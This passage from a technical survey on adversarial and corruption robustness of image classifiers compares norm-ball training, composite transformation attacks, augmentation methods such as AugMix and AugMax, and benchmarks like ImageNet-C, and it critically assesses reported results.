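Mixing l_inf and l_1 changes had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing them would not lower a linear classifier's accuracy any further. If changes from one ball can move the score by at most A and changes from the other by at most B, a mixture with weights β and 1 − β can move it by at most βA + (1 − β)B, which is never more than the larger of A and B. This argument doesn't apply to rotations, because they rearrange the image instead of adding something to it.

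### Chains of colour, lighting and rotation

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, let the attacker apply five transformations in a row, with or without an l_inf perturbation. The attacker can shift the hue by any angle, scale saturation and contrast by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, change brightness by up to 0.2 and rotate the image by up to 10 degrees. Unrestricted hue shifts probably fail to preserve the label for some ImageNet classes, such as fruits that differ mainly in colour.

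The attack uses gradient steps to adjust each transformation's setting, such as the rotation angle. It also searches for a damaging order among the 720 possible orders of six transformations. To do this, it keeps a weight for each transformation at each position and blends the transformed images using these weights. It then adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss and converts them back into a single order.

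The order of combined perturbations affects how often an attack succeeds. On ImageNet, rotating the hue and then adding an l_inf change made an l_inf-trained network misclassify 72.3% of the images it had classified correctly. Reversing the order lowered this to 64.6%. A hue change may weaken an l_inf change already in the image, whereas an l_inf change added afterwards can be fitted to the new colours.

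Hsiung and colleagues trained on images produced by this attack. They started from networks that already resisted l_inf changes because training from scratch was unstable. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack in an l_inf ball of radius 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Five transformations | Five and l_inf | l_inf alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
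| Standard | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l_inf ball | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 | 49.2 |
| Composite, random order | 82.3 | 66.0 | 18.8 | 38.7 |
| Composite, searched order | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 | 41.9 |

Networks trained on the norm ball were half as accurate under the five transformations as networks given standard training. The effect was similar on ImageNet, where accuracy was 20.6% after standard training, 9.0% after l_inf training and 38.9% after composite training. Composite training gave less l_inf robustness than l_inf training did. The difference on CIFAR-10 was about seven points with the searched order and more than ten with random order, and on ImageNet it was eight.

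Training on random transformations helped less than training on transformations found by search. Hsiung and colleagues transformed a copy of the CIFAR-10 training data, using random settings and orders, then ran ordinary l_inf training on that copy. A network that was already l_inf-robust before this training reached 47.5% accuracy under the five transformations, compared with 67.8% for composite training on the same architecture. Part of the difference may be because the random changes were fixed in advance, so the network never saw new ones.

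The composite figures are less certain than figures from a full grid search would be, because the settings are continuous and the same kind of attack produced both the training and the test images. A version of the attack that adjusted all settings jointly fooled the l_inf-trained network on 72.0% of the images that the network had first classified correctly, compared with 95.8% for the version that adjusted one transformation at a time. A better search might also lower the accuracy of the composite networks.

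### Augmentation without adversarial training

Ordinary augmentation gives almost no protection against l_p attacks. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used PGD to attack CIFAR-10 networks trained with ten established augmentation methods. Without any of them, accuracy under attack was 0.43%. Random erasing, which blanks out part of each picture, gave 0.80%. AutoAugment and RandAugment, which apply varied sequences of geometric and colour changes, gave 2.42% and 3.72%, and AugMix gave 4.75%. The highest accuracy was 13.73%, for a method that does not preserve labels because it blends pairs of pictures and their labels.

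In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) examined whether newer augmentation methods themselves produce the gains that earlier studies credited to them, since those studies had always combined them with classical augmentation. They tested Cutout, images from a diffusion model and three blending methods (MixUp, Manifold MixUp and CutMix). They applied each method to between 10% and 100% of the training images, with and without a classical mixture of rotation, colour changes and horizontal flips.

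The classical mixture improved accuracy under attack by a wide margin, and no combination ranks above it in the paper's summary. Without it, the three blending methods clearly reduced accuracy under PGD, and Cutout reduced it slightly. The diffusion images made little difference. For most of the newer methods, the share of augmented images also mattered a lot, although earlier studies had usually tried only one value.

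These gains are real but add little security. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose attacks just large enough to reveal differences between the methods, with an l_inf radius of 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius. The networks still misclassified about half or more of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. The study therefore shows that classical augmentation makes an undefended network somewhat harder to fool, but not that it can replace adversarial training.

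Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also measured how often a random change of the same size altered a network's prediction. On CIFAR-10 this happened about 1% of the time or less, while PGD succeeded on most images. Augmentation methods that made predictions less stable under random changes also tended to leave the network more vulnerable to PGD.

### Augmentation added to adversarial training

Augmentation can help when the trainer still searches a norm ball. In the simplest version, the trainer draws a random transformation T, then looks for the worst pixel change δ to the transformed picture and minimises

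E[ max over ||δ||_inf ≤ ε of loss(f(T(x) + δ), y) ].

The network has to withstand the whole ball around each copy, but the loss is only an average over the transformations.

Augmentation is meant to reduce robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. On CIFAR-10, the fall usually begins soon after the trainer lowers the learning rate. Three earlier studies had found that augmentation beyond padding and random cropping did not improve the best accuracy under attack. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that such augmentation does improve it if the trainer also keeps a running average of the network's weights. At each step, the new average is 99.9% of the old one plus 0.1% of the current weights.

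With weight averaging, CutMix raised accuracy under attack by 3.06 points over padding and cropping, while MixUp raised it by only 0.91. Rebuffi and colleagues' best network reached 60.07% accuracy at an l_inf radius of 8/255 under a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack, about three points above the previous best without extra data. They explain the gain by comparing weight averaging to a vote among earlier versions of the network. The vote helps most when those versions are equally accurate but make different mistakes, and CutMix keeps them accurate for longer.

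CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, so the images it produces do not form a set of label-preserving augmentations. Cutout, which keeps the label, also gave a clear improvement over padding and cropping, though it did not stop robust overfitting. With either augmentation, resistance to l_inf attacks depends on the search inside the norm ball during training. Rebuffi and colleagues' result therefore does not conflict with that of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, who trained without such a search.

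### Why the strength of the attack matters

A network may score well under attack because it is robust or because the attack is weak. Gradient masking is a common cause of weak attacks. It occurs when the loss is so flat or irregular around an image that following its gradient does not lead to the changes that would cause a misclassification.

Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained on MNIST with an l_inf ball of radius 0.3 learned a first layer that ignores pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0 (black), so this layer removes any allowed l_inf change to them. An l_1 or l_2 attacker can raise a few pixels far above 0.3, but PGD misses these changes because the gradient is zero at black pixels. Attacks that use only the network's outputs did find them.

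Networks trained on a combination of strong gradient attacks in the l_1, l_2 and l_inf norms appeared robust to gradient attacks in all three. But they had learned to defeat gradient attacks without becoming equally robust to other attacks, and the best of them classified only 52.4% of images correctly when the tests also included attacks that don't use gradients.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to make such errors less likely. It combines two forms of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, an attack that searches for the nearest misclassified image, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack requires no tuning, so different groups can compare their results. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, uses it as the standard test.

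PGD alone can rank networks incorrectly by robustness. On SVHN, Hsiung and colleagues' composite network scored 54.1% under 20-step PGD, slightly above the 53.3% of a network trained with TRADES, an established l_inf method. Under AutoAttack, however, the composite network scored 38.2%, below the TRADES network's 44.2%.

AutoAttack is a fixed collection of attacks, so an unusual defence may defeat it by accident. A convincing test therefore adds an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence to get round it. More simply, a test is suspect if an undefended network's accuracy under attack is not close to zero at the usual radius, or if several gradient steps do less damage than one. Testing every member of a finite augmentation set requires none of these precautions.

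AutoAttack also measures only robustness to perturbations within norm balls. Hsiung and colleagues ranked the top ten l_inf networks on RobustBench by accuracy under AutoAttack and under their composite attacks, which apply several perturbations in sequence. The rank correlation with AutoAttack was 0.36 when the sequence was random and 0.38 when it was searched for, where 1 means identical rankings. They conclude that l_inf rankings are an incomplete measure of robustness. That is probably true, but these correlations are weak evidence for it. Correlations based on only ten networks are very uncertain, and the rankings from the two composite attacks agreed even less with each other, at 0.16.

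### A claim of robustness from augmentation

Wang and colleagues show that existing methods achieve little, and propose one that reaches 48.83% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 with 92.29% clean accuracy. They first train a generator to make small l_inf changes, of up to 0.03, that raise a classifier's loss. They re-randomize the classifier's weights at the start of each epoch so that the generator's changes do not depend on any particular network. They then freeze the generator and use its output as an augmentation, together with random erasing, AugMix and soft labels, which give the true class slightly less than 100% and divide the rest among the other classes.

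This avoids a worst-case step during training. In the paper's comparison, training took just under 7 hours with the method and 10 hours and 43 minutes with PGD. The saving is modest compared with those from fast adversarial training, where LIET nearly matched PGD training in less than half the time.

The robustness figure is doubtful. Wang and colleagues used neither AutoAttack nor an adaptive attack, and they do not report the radius of their test attacks. Their PGD-trained network scored 48.95% under a single gradient step but 68.00% under ten-step PGD. They attribute the high PGD score to training on the same attack, but that would not normally make ten steps less damaging than one step of the same total size, so the PGD test may be weak. In another of their tests, an undefended ResNet-18 kept 20.93% accuracy under PGD, while standard networks in the studies by Tramèr and Boneh and by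 Hsiung and colleagues scored zero.

The soft labels are another reason for caution. Adding them to RandAugment raised accuracy under a single-step gradient attack from 6.37% to 43.48%. Wang and colleagues think soft labels smooth the boundary between classes. But soft labels also train a network to keep its scores closer together, which can make gradients less useful to an attacker without moving the boundary much. Testing with a gradient-free attack would help distinguish these explanations.

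The ten established methods scored poorly even against a weak PGD test, and a stronger attack could only lower their scores.

### Transformation labels on ImageNet

The same questions apply to Amerehi and Healy's method of training a classifier with extra outputs that identify how an image has changed. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (Amerehi and Healy, 2024) introduced the method for ordinary augmentation. For example, the label for a noisy image of a horse gives most of the weight to "horse" and 5% to 10% to "noise". At test time, the classifier ignores the transformation outputs and picks the class with the highest score.

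In the ImageNet experiment, Amerehi and Healy fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ten epochs on ten-step PGD examples with an l_inf radius of 0.03 and gave 3% of the label's weight to the alteration. The table shows error rates in per cent. The last column shows the error rate under 40-step PGD at the same radius.

| Training | Clean | Common corruptions | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.87 | 58.06 | 94.06 |
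| Adversarial | 32.18 | 71.41 | 70.32 |
| Adversarial, transformation labels | 26.70 | 66.43 | 32.70 |

The labels appear to cut the error under attack by more than half. The last network would correctly classify 73.3% of clean images and 67.3% of attacked ones, so the attack would lower its accuracy by only six percentage points.

Hsiung and colleagues ran AutoAttack on an l_inf-trained ResNet-50 from RobustBench. The network's accuracy was 62.4% on clean ImageNet pictures and 28.9% under attack at a radius of 4/255, about half the radius Amerehi and Healy used. Larger networks generally do better on this test, so 28.9% is far from the best result on RobustBench, but it is for the same architecture and a stronger attack. For Amerehi and Healy's result to hold, a small change to the labels would have to more than double this accuracy at nearly twice the radius.

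Amerehi and Healy did not run AutoAttack, and the extra outputs could easily make PGD less effective. An attacker can raise the loss over all outputs by moving probability from the true class to the output for "altered picture". The program ignores that output, so its answer stays the same. If the test attack worked this way, part of the perturbation did nothing to change the answer. An adaptive attack would remove the extra outputs first and raise the score of a wrong class directly. The standard network also kept about 6% accuracy under this PGD test, while a standard ResNet-50 in Hsiung and colleagues' tests had none at half the radius.

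Until someone runs such an attack, 32.70% is best read as a lower bound on the network's true error. The lower clean error, 26.70% compared with 32.18%, is better supported because it does not depend on any attack.

Amerehi and Healy (2025) argue in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* that standard tests can inflate robustness scores. They compute a single-step FGSM perturbation, transform it slightly, and add it to the image. They report that this fools networks that do well against AutoAttack and ordinary FGSM. The implications for norm-ball robustness depend on the transformation. Shifting a perturbation sideways leaves its l_inf norm the same, so a network that fails on the result is less robust inside the ball than its AutoAttack score indicated. A transformation that enlarges the perturbation takes the image outside the ball, where no robustness was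 claimed.

### Attacks that neither side planned for

The main security objection to augmentation sets is that an attacker can use perturbations outside them. For example, the network trained on rotations and shifts had no accuracy under l_inf attack. The same objection applies to norm balls, since networks trained on them did badly against rotations and colour changes. A fairer comparison uses attacks that neither kind of training included.

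Training on a set of transformations may also protect against similar ones outside the set. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet pictures, half of which had a semi-transparent geometric pattern laid over them. The networks became more robust to patterns with a different structure, but not to patterns in new colours. Such patterns hardly affect people's ability to recognise the pictures. Six volunteers who labelled pictures from ten classes averaged more than 93% accuracy at every opacity tested.

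Zimmerli and colleagues also compared 36 existing networks on six groups of changes, including these patterns, colour changes and artistic renderings. On average, networks with ten times as many parameters failed about 13 percentage points less often, and those with ten times as much training data about 3 points less often. Larger networks tended to have more data, so these figures overlap. Every network was tested on the same changes, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to an attacker who searches for a particular network's weaknesses.

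Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed perceptual adversarial training in 2021 to cover many attacks with a single perturbation set. It replaces pixel distance with the difference between a neural network's internal responses to two pictures, and allows every change below a limit on that difference. Hsiung and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test two networks trained this way. One measured distance with its own responses and the other with those of AlexNet, an older network.

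Under AutoAttack in an l_inf ball, which neither had trained on, the two networks trained on the perceptual set scored 30.2% and 28.8%, compared with 49.2% for the l_inf-trained network and zero for standard training. Under the five chained transformations they scored 17.5% and 12.2%, compared with 44.2% for standard training. Training on the perceptual set therefore helped against unfamiliar pixel changes but made the networks more vulnerable to changes of colour and lighting.

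*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) tested norm-ball training on twelve attacks. These include smooth warping, recolouring, artificial snow and a kaleidoscope pattern, with settings that the attacker optimises. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks were also trained with a consistency penalty on the l_2 distance between the logits for a clean image and for a version changed by an attack or by random noise. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstood all twelve attacks on it.

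| Training | Clean | l_inf | Warping | Recolouring | Average of 12 | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 ball | 91.1 | 29.4 | 0.8 | 33.7 | 44.3 | 0.1 |
| l_2 ball, attack penalty | 89.6 | 34.2 | 17.4 | 51.0 | 48.9 | 5.9 |
| l_inf ball | 85.5 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 48.7 | 1.3 |
| l_inf ball, attack penalty | 83.2 | 51.5 | 19.5 | 61.0 | 50.0 | 5.5 |
| l_inf ball, noise penalty | 78.0 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 51.6 | 8.4 |

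The l_inf-trained network classified about half the images correctly on average, but an attacker who could pick the best of the twelve attacks for each image would fool it almost 99% of the time. The noise penalty, which requires no search, improved accuracy under warping the most, but it reduced accuracy by more than seven points on clean images and ten points under l_inf attack. The comparison includes no network trained on an augmentation set, so it does not show which kind of set better prepares a network for unforeseen attacks.

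Dai and colleagues support the penalty with a bound on the gap between a network's losses under two attacks. The gap is at most a constant times the sum of the average distances that each attack can move the logits, plus a term that shrinks with more data. Training on the first attack directly reduces the distance for that attack, but it reduces the distance for the second only if the added stability carries over. The bound therefore does not guarantee protection against an unknown attack.

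Earlier defences against unforeseen attacks have not done much better. Variation regularisation, a successor to perceptual training, penalises the largest difference between the classifier's outputs for any two attacked versions of an image. In Dai and colleagues' test, adding it to l_inf training raised the share of images that withstood all twelve attacks from 1.3% to 5.1%.

A defender can also add new attacks to the training as they appear, which Dai and colleagues call continual robust training. They first trained on an l_2 ball, then added warping, l_inf changes and recolouring, fine-tuning for ten epochs each time. Fine-tuning on warping alone lowered accuracy under l_2 attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. When both the initial training and the fine-tuning included the attack penalty, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

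The most balanced version drew one of the known attacks for each batch, favouring those with the highest loss, and added the penalty. After all four stages, the network withstood all four attacks on 34.9% of images. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks gave 37.4% but took 61 hours in total, compared with 27 for fine-tuning. Training from scratch also outperformed fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

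The designer of an augmentation set could extend it in the same way when attackers start using a new transformation. Each update in Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment took about three hours. Until the defender notices the new attack and finishes the update, the network in use has only whatever protection carries over from its earlier training.

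## Effects on resistance to natural image changes

Researchers measure resistance to natural changes, such as fog, a cheap camera or an artist's style, by average accuracy, because nobody chooses these changes to fool a particular classifier. Searching for the worst-case change during training is therefore worth the computation only if training on the hardest changes also improves accuracy on ordinary ones.

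### Measuring corruption robustness

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built in 2019, applies 15 common corruptions to the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. Three are types of noise, four are types of blur, four are weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, so there are 75 altered versions of every photograph. Classifiers tested on ImageNet-C must not be trained on these 15 corruptions.

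The benchmark's main score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = ( E_1,c + … + E_5,c ) / ( A_1,c + … + A_5,c ),

where E_s,c is the network's error rate at severity s and A_s,c is that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios in per cent, so AlexNet scores 100 and a lower score is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error gives easier corruptions more weight. AlexNet's error is about 57% on brightness changes and 92% on impulse noise, so one extra point of error adds 1.8 points to the first ratio and 1.1 to the second. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, give a standard ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7, which corresponds to 39.2% accuracy on the corrupted photographs.

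A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative mCE, which measures only how much the error rises from clean to corrupted images. On this measure ResNet-50 scores about 105, slightly worse than AlexNet.

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 corruptions to the CIFAR test images. Papers usually report plain average accuracy on them.

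### Test sets without synthetic changes

Other test sets measure natural distribution shift. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 in 2019 by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Networks still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. PACS and DomainNet each show their classes in several styles, so researchers can train on photographs and test on sketches.

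A sketch in ImageNet-R is not an altered copy of any training photograph, so a low robust risk guarantees nothing about it.

### From random mixtures to the worst mixture

AugMix, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2019, became the standard augmentation method for corruptions. It sends an image x through three chains in parallel, each with one to three randomly chosen operations such as rotation or posterising. The list of operations leaves out those that overlap with ImageNet-C. AugMix then blends the three results c_1(x), c_2(x) and c_3(x) with each other and with the original:

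x' = m × x + (1 − m) × [ w_1 × c_1(x) + w_2 × c_2(x) + w_3 × c_3(x) ].

The weights are random, and w_1 to w_3 add up to 1. A consistency penalty compares the outputs for the original and two such mixtures. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean KL divergence of each output from the average of all three.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, keep the random chains but search for the most damaging weights:

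1. Draw three chains at random, and start from random values of m and w.
2. Take gradient steps on the weights to raise the loss, up to ten on CIFAR and five on ImageNet. Clip m to between 0 and 1, and keep the w values positive with a sum of 1.
3. Stop early once the mixture fools the network.
4. Train on the average of the losses on the original and the mixture, plus a consistency penalty on the outputs for the original, an AugMix copy and the mixture found.

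Once the chains are drawn, the perturbation set consists of the original image, its three transformed copies and every blend of them. The search over this set is short because only three numbers can vary. On one graphics card, an ImageNet epoch took 2,669 seconds with standard training, 3,622 with AugMix, 5,264 with AugMax and 37,162 with PGD training.

The table gives average accuracy on corrupted test images in per cent.

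| Test set and network | Standard | AugMix | AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-40-2 | 73.7 | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C, WideResNet-40-2 | 46.8 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 | 23.9 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 35.0 |

Random mixing with a penalty provides most of the improvement. The small gain in the last column does not come from the worst-case search alone, because the AugMax networks also have a new normalisation layer, DuBIN. Normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network. DuBIN keeps separate statistics for original and altered images, and normalises half of the channels one image at a time. The effect of the search can be isolated because Wang and colleagues also trained AugMix networks with DuBIN, and both methods with DuBN, a simpler layer that only separates the statistics.

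| Layer and test set | AugMix | AugMax | Gain from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuBN, CIFAR-10-C | 89.11 | 89.60 | 0.49 |
| DuBN, CIFAR-100-C | 64.07 | 65.06 | 0.99 |
| DuBIN, CIFAR-10-C | 89.74 | 90.67 | 0.93 |
| DuBIN, CIFAR-100-C | 65.02 | 66.35 | 1.33 |

Searching for the worst weights adds 0.5 to 1.3 points, while AugMix adds 15 to 18 points over standard training. With three runs per method and standard deviations of up to 0.6 points, the smallest gain could be due to chance. On ImageNet-C, AugMax and the new layer together add 0.4 points. DeepAugment, which makes varied copies of images by passing them through image-to-image networks with randomly disturbed weights, adds 11 points to AugMix on the same test. Greater variety therefore helped far more on ImageNet-C than searching for the worst mixture.

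Searching more thoroughly for hard augmentations can lower accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix reached 62.7%. Searching for the worst settings of the operations, such as rotation angles, while leaving the weights random lowered this to 56.9%. Searching over both settings and weights gave 38.7%, well below the 48.5% of standard training. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of variety, because the search keeps producing similar hard images. The search may also pick settings that do not preserve the label. In AugMax, continuing the search for longer after the first error lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 90.7% to 90.2%.

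### Larger changes of style

Zheng, Huai and Zhang (2023), in *AdvST*, do search over the settings of the operations, and with better results. Their goal is to train on one style of picture and do well on others. For each training image, the method randomly picks a chain of up to three of twelve standard augmentations, then takes 20 to 50 gradient steps on its settings to maximise

loss(f(x'), y) − λ × ||v' − v||²,

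where v and v' are the network's internal features for the original and the altered image. There is no fixed limit on the change. The second term is meant to stop the search from erasing the object, although it relies on the same network that is being trained. The altered pictures go into a pool, which keeps those from the last two to five rounds, and the network trains on the pool together with the originals.

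The table shows average accuracy on unseen styles, in per cent. ME-ADA runs a similar search but changes pixels directly.

| Training | MNIST to four other digit sets | PACS, photographs to three styles | DomainNet, photographs to five styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ME-ADA | 59.3 | 39.6 | 24.7 |
| RandAugment | 66.4 | 44.6 | 26.3 |
| AugMix | – | 40.8 | 26.5 |
| Best other method | 74.8 | 52.5 | 26.9 |
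| AdvST | 80.1 | 64.1 | 27.1 |

Replacing ME-ADA's pixel changes with transformations raised accuracy on the digits from 59.3% to 77.0%, and adding two loss terms raised it to 80.0%. The first gain is unusually direct evidence on the choice of perturbation set, because both versions search for damaging changes and differ only in the kind of change. ME-ADA keeps its images close to the originals, as a norm ball would, though it does not use one.

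The main comparisons do not include a baseline that applies the same twelve augmentations with random settings, so they cannot show how much the search contributes. Some of the digit gains may also come from inverting the brightness, which turns MNIST's white-on-black digits into dark digits on a light background, like those in many of the house-number photographs used for testing. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, AdvST is only 0.6 points better than AugMix.

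*Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2021) compares random and worst-case edits made with the same image generator. Its method, NaTra, converts a photograph into the generator's internal code and finds directions that change one attribute, such as the angle of a face. It then moves the code along those directions to raise the classifier's loss. The "random edits" baseline adds random noise to the code. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for five tasks on faces and two on animals and vehicles.

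| Task | Standard | l_inf training | Random edits | NaTra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 96.82 | 95.86 | 97.12 | 98.11 |
| Gender | 90.32 | 91.41 | 91.56 | 93.10 |
| Smiling | 84.16 | 84.28 | 86.12 | 86.33 |
| Age | 79.76 | 79.81 | 81.79 | 80.18 |
| Identity | 75.87 | 75.69 | 76.16 | 77.02 |
| Cats | 92.36 | 92.50 | 93.25 | 94.15 |
| Cars | 90.10 | 91.05 | 90.69 | 92.86 |

NaTra scores 0.2 to 2.2 points higher than random edits on six of the seven tasks and 1.6 points lower on age. It also uses softened labels and a separate limit for each image, so the search may not account for all of the difference. The paper's text gives an improvement of about 8% over l_inf training, but the largest gap in its tables is 2.3 points. The tables report accuracy on test images with no named shift, so they are better evidence of ordinary generalisation than of resistance to a change of lighting or pose.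 In Robey, Hassani and Pappas's tests on real changes of conditions, random and worst-of-k draws from a generator also usually scored within a few points of each other.

### Norm balls and spatial frequency

Klim Kireev, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found in 2021 that norm-ball training can improve accuracy on common corruptions if the radius is well chosen, which in practice means much smaller than the radius usually used to resist attacks. They also found that it did better than training on plain Gaussian noise, which tends to overfit to the noise strength used, so the network gains less at other strengths.

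Adversarial training often does not improve accuracy on naturally altered images. In the AugMax study, a PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 47.7% on CIFAR-100-C, slightly below the 48.5% from standard training. Corruptions lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 13 points, compared with 30 for the standard one, but its clean accuracy was already 17 points lower. Adding AugMix images to PGD training gave 51.4%, still far below the 62.7% from AugMix alone. On ImageNet, Amerehi and Healy's l_inf training raised the error on common corruptions from 58% to 71%.

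These averages combine gains on some corruptions with losses on others. In 2019, Dong Yin and colleagues explained the pattern in terms of spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. Pixel noise varies from one pixel to the next, so it has a lot of high-frequency content, while fog varies smoothly and is mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues added wave patterns to test images, one frequency at a time, and recorded the errors. Networks with standard training coped with only the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise made networks much more resistant to high frequencies but less resistant to low ones.

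A network trained on small pixel changes learns to rely less on fine detail and more on broad shapes and shading. It then does better on noise and many kinds of blur, which removes fine detail anyway, but worse on fog and low contrast. Low contrast may be especially harmful after l_inf training. If a marking differs from its surroundings by 0.1 in brightness, cutting the contrast to a quarter leaves a difference of 0.025, which is smaller than the changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.031) that the network has learned to ignore.

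Yin and colleagues found that training with a varied mixture of augmentations improved robustness more evenly across corruptions. An augmentation set can include strong contrast and colour changes, which a small l_inf ball excludes.

### Likeness between training and test changes

An augmentation set may help only because its transformations resemble the test corruptions. Eric Mintun, Alexander Kirillov and Saining Xie tested this in 2021. They used a network's internal features to describe what each transformation does to images, and measured the distance from each test corruption to the nearest augmented samples. They used the nearest samples rather than the average because a network can learn from a few similar examples in a very varied set. Error on a corruption tended to be lower when this distance was smaller.

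Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, including wave patterns and sparkles. Several recent augmentation methods did considerably worse on corruptions chosen this way, so their ImageNet-C scores had made their robustness look more general than it was.

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang measured this transfer in *Beyond Lp Norms*. For each of 24 transformations, they trained an ImageNet network on random settings of that transformation, then tested it on the others with a worst-of-50 attack. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a network trained without augmentation. Where the training and test groups are the same, the average leaves out the transformation used in training.

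| Training on | Geometric | Noise | Blur | Brightness and contrast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 10 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | 6 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| Blur | −1 | 3 | 8 | −6 | 0 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Weather | −2 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 9 |

Robustness transferred within groups, with gains of 6 to 20 points, but hardly at all between groups, where the average change was −0.25 points. Training on noise or blur made networks less robust to changes in brightness and contrast, which is consistent with the frequency account. With only ten classes, transfer between groups was slightly better, at 2.3 points.

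Training on all 24 transformations, with one drawn at random for each image, raised average accuracy under the attacks from 21.4% to 50.0% and clean accuracy from 68.4% to 71.8%. Sehwag and colleagues also found that, on the ten-class data, single random draws gave similar robustness to worst-of-10 training with about a sixth of the computation. For broad protection, adding new groups of transformations is therefore probably more useful than searching harder within one group.

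Training on one group of corruptions sometimes improves accuracy on others. In the AugMax study, adversarial noise training, which learns the most damaging settings for Gaussian noise, reached 35.3% accuracy on the Tiny-ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise, compared with 24.4% for standard training and 37.6% for AugMix.

*Suppress and Diversify* reports more recent figures that show which gains extend to the corruptions introduced by Mintun and colleagues. The table gives the reduction in mCE, in points, for a ResNet-50. TrivialAugment applies one random operation to each image. Mixup blends images and does not preserve labels.

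| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| TrivialAugment | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Mixup | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| S&D | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| S&D, added to AugMix | 4.7 | −0.6 |

S&D, the paper's own method, compares the first layer's responses to clean and corrupted images early in training. It keeps the half of the filters whose responses change least and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the kept filters. Its gains shrink or disappear on the new corruptions, whereas AugMix helps about equally on both sets, so similarity to ImageNet-C cannot fully explain why AugMix works.

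### From corruptions to real shifts

In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to synthetic changes carries over to natural ones. More accurate networks tend to do better on shifted images, so they measured effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted images beyond what clean accuracy predicts. Networks that were robust to synthetic changes often had little or no effective robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main way to improve effective robustness, but it helped only in some cases and left large gaps in accuracy.

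In the AugMax study, AugMix raised the accuracy of a ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-10-C from 71.7% to 89.1%. On CIFAR-10.1, the standard and AugMix networks both scored 88.9%, and the AugMax network scored 90.6%. Recht and colleagues had found that each extra point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 went with about 1.7 extra points on CIFAR-10.1. AugMix and AugMax raised clean accuracy by 0.65 and 0.79 points, so the expected gains on CIFAR-10.1 were about 1.1 and 1.3 points. AugMix gained nothing, and AugMax gained 1.7 points, 0.4 more than expected. With only about 2,000 test images, both differences from the expected gains are within chance, so neither method showed detectable effective robustness to this shift.

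On ImageNet-R, by contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues reported when they introduced the dataset that AugMix lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from about 64% to 59%, and that combining AugMix with DeepAugment lowered it to about 53%. Renditions often lack the texture of the real object, so augmentations that disturb texture may help by pushing a network to rely more on shape. CIFAR-10.1 differs from CIFAR-10 in subtler ways that no augmentation in AugMix imitates.

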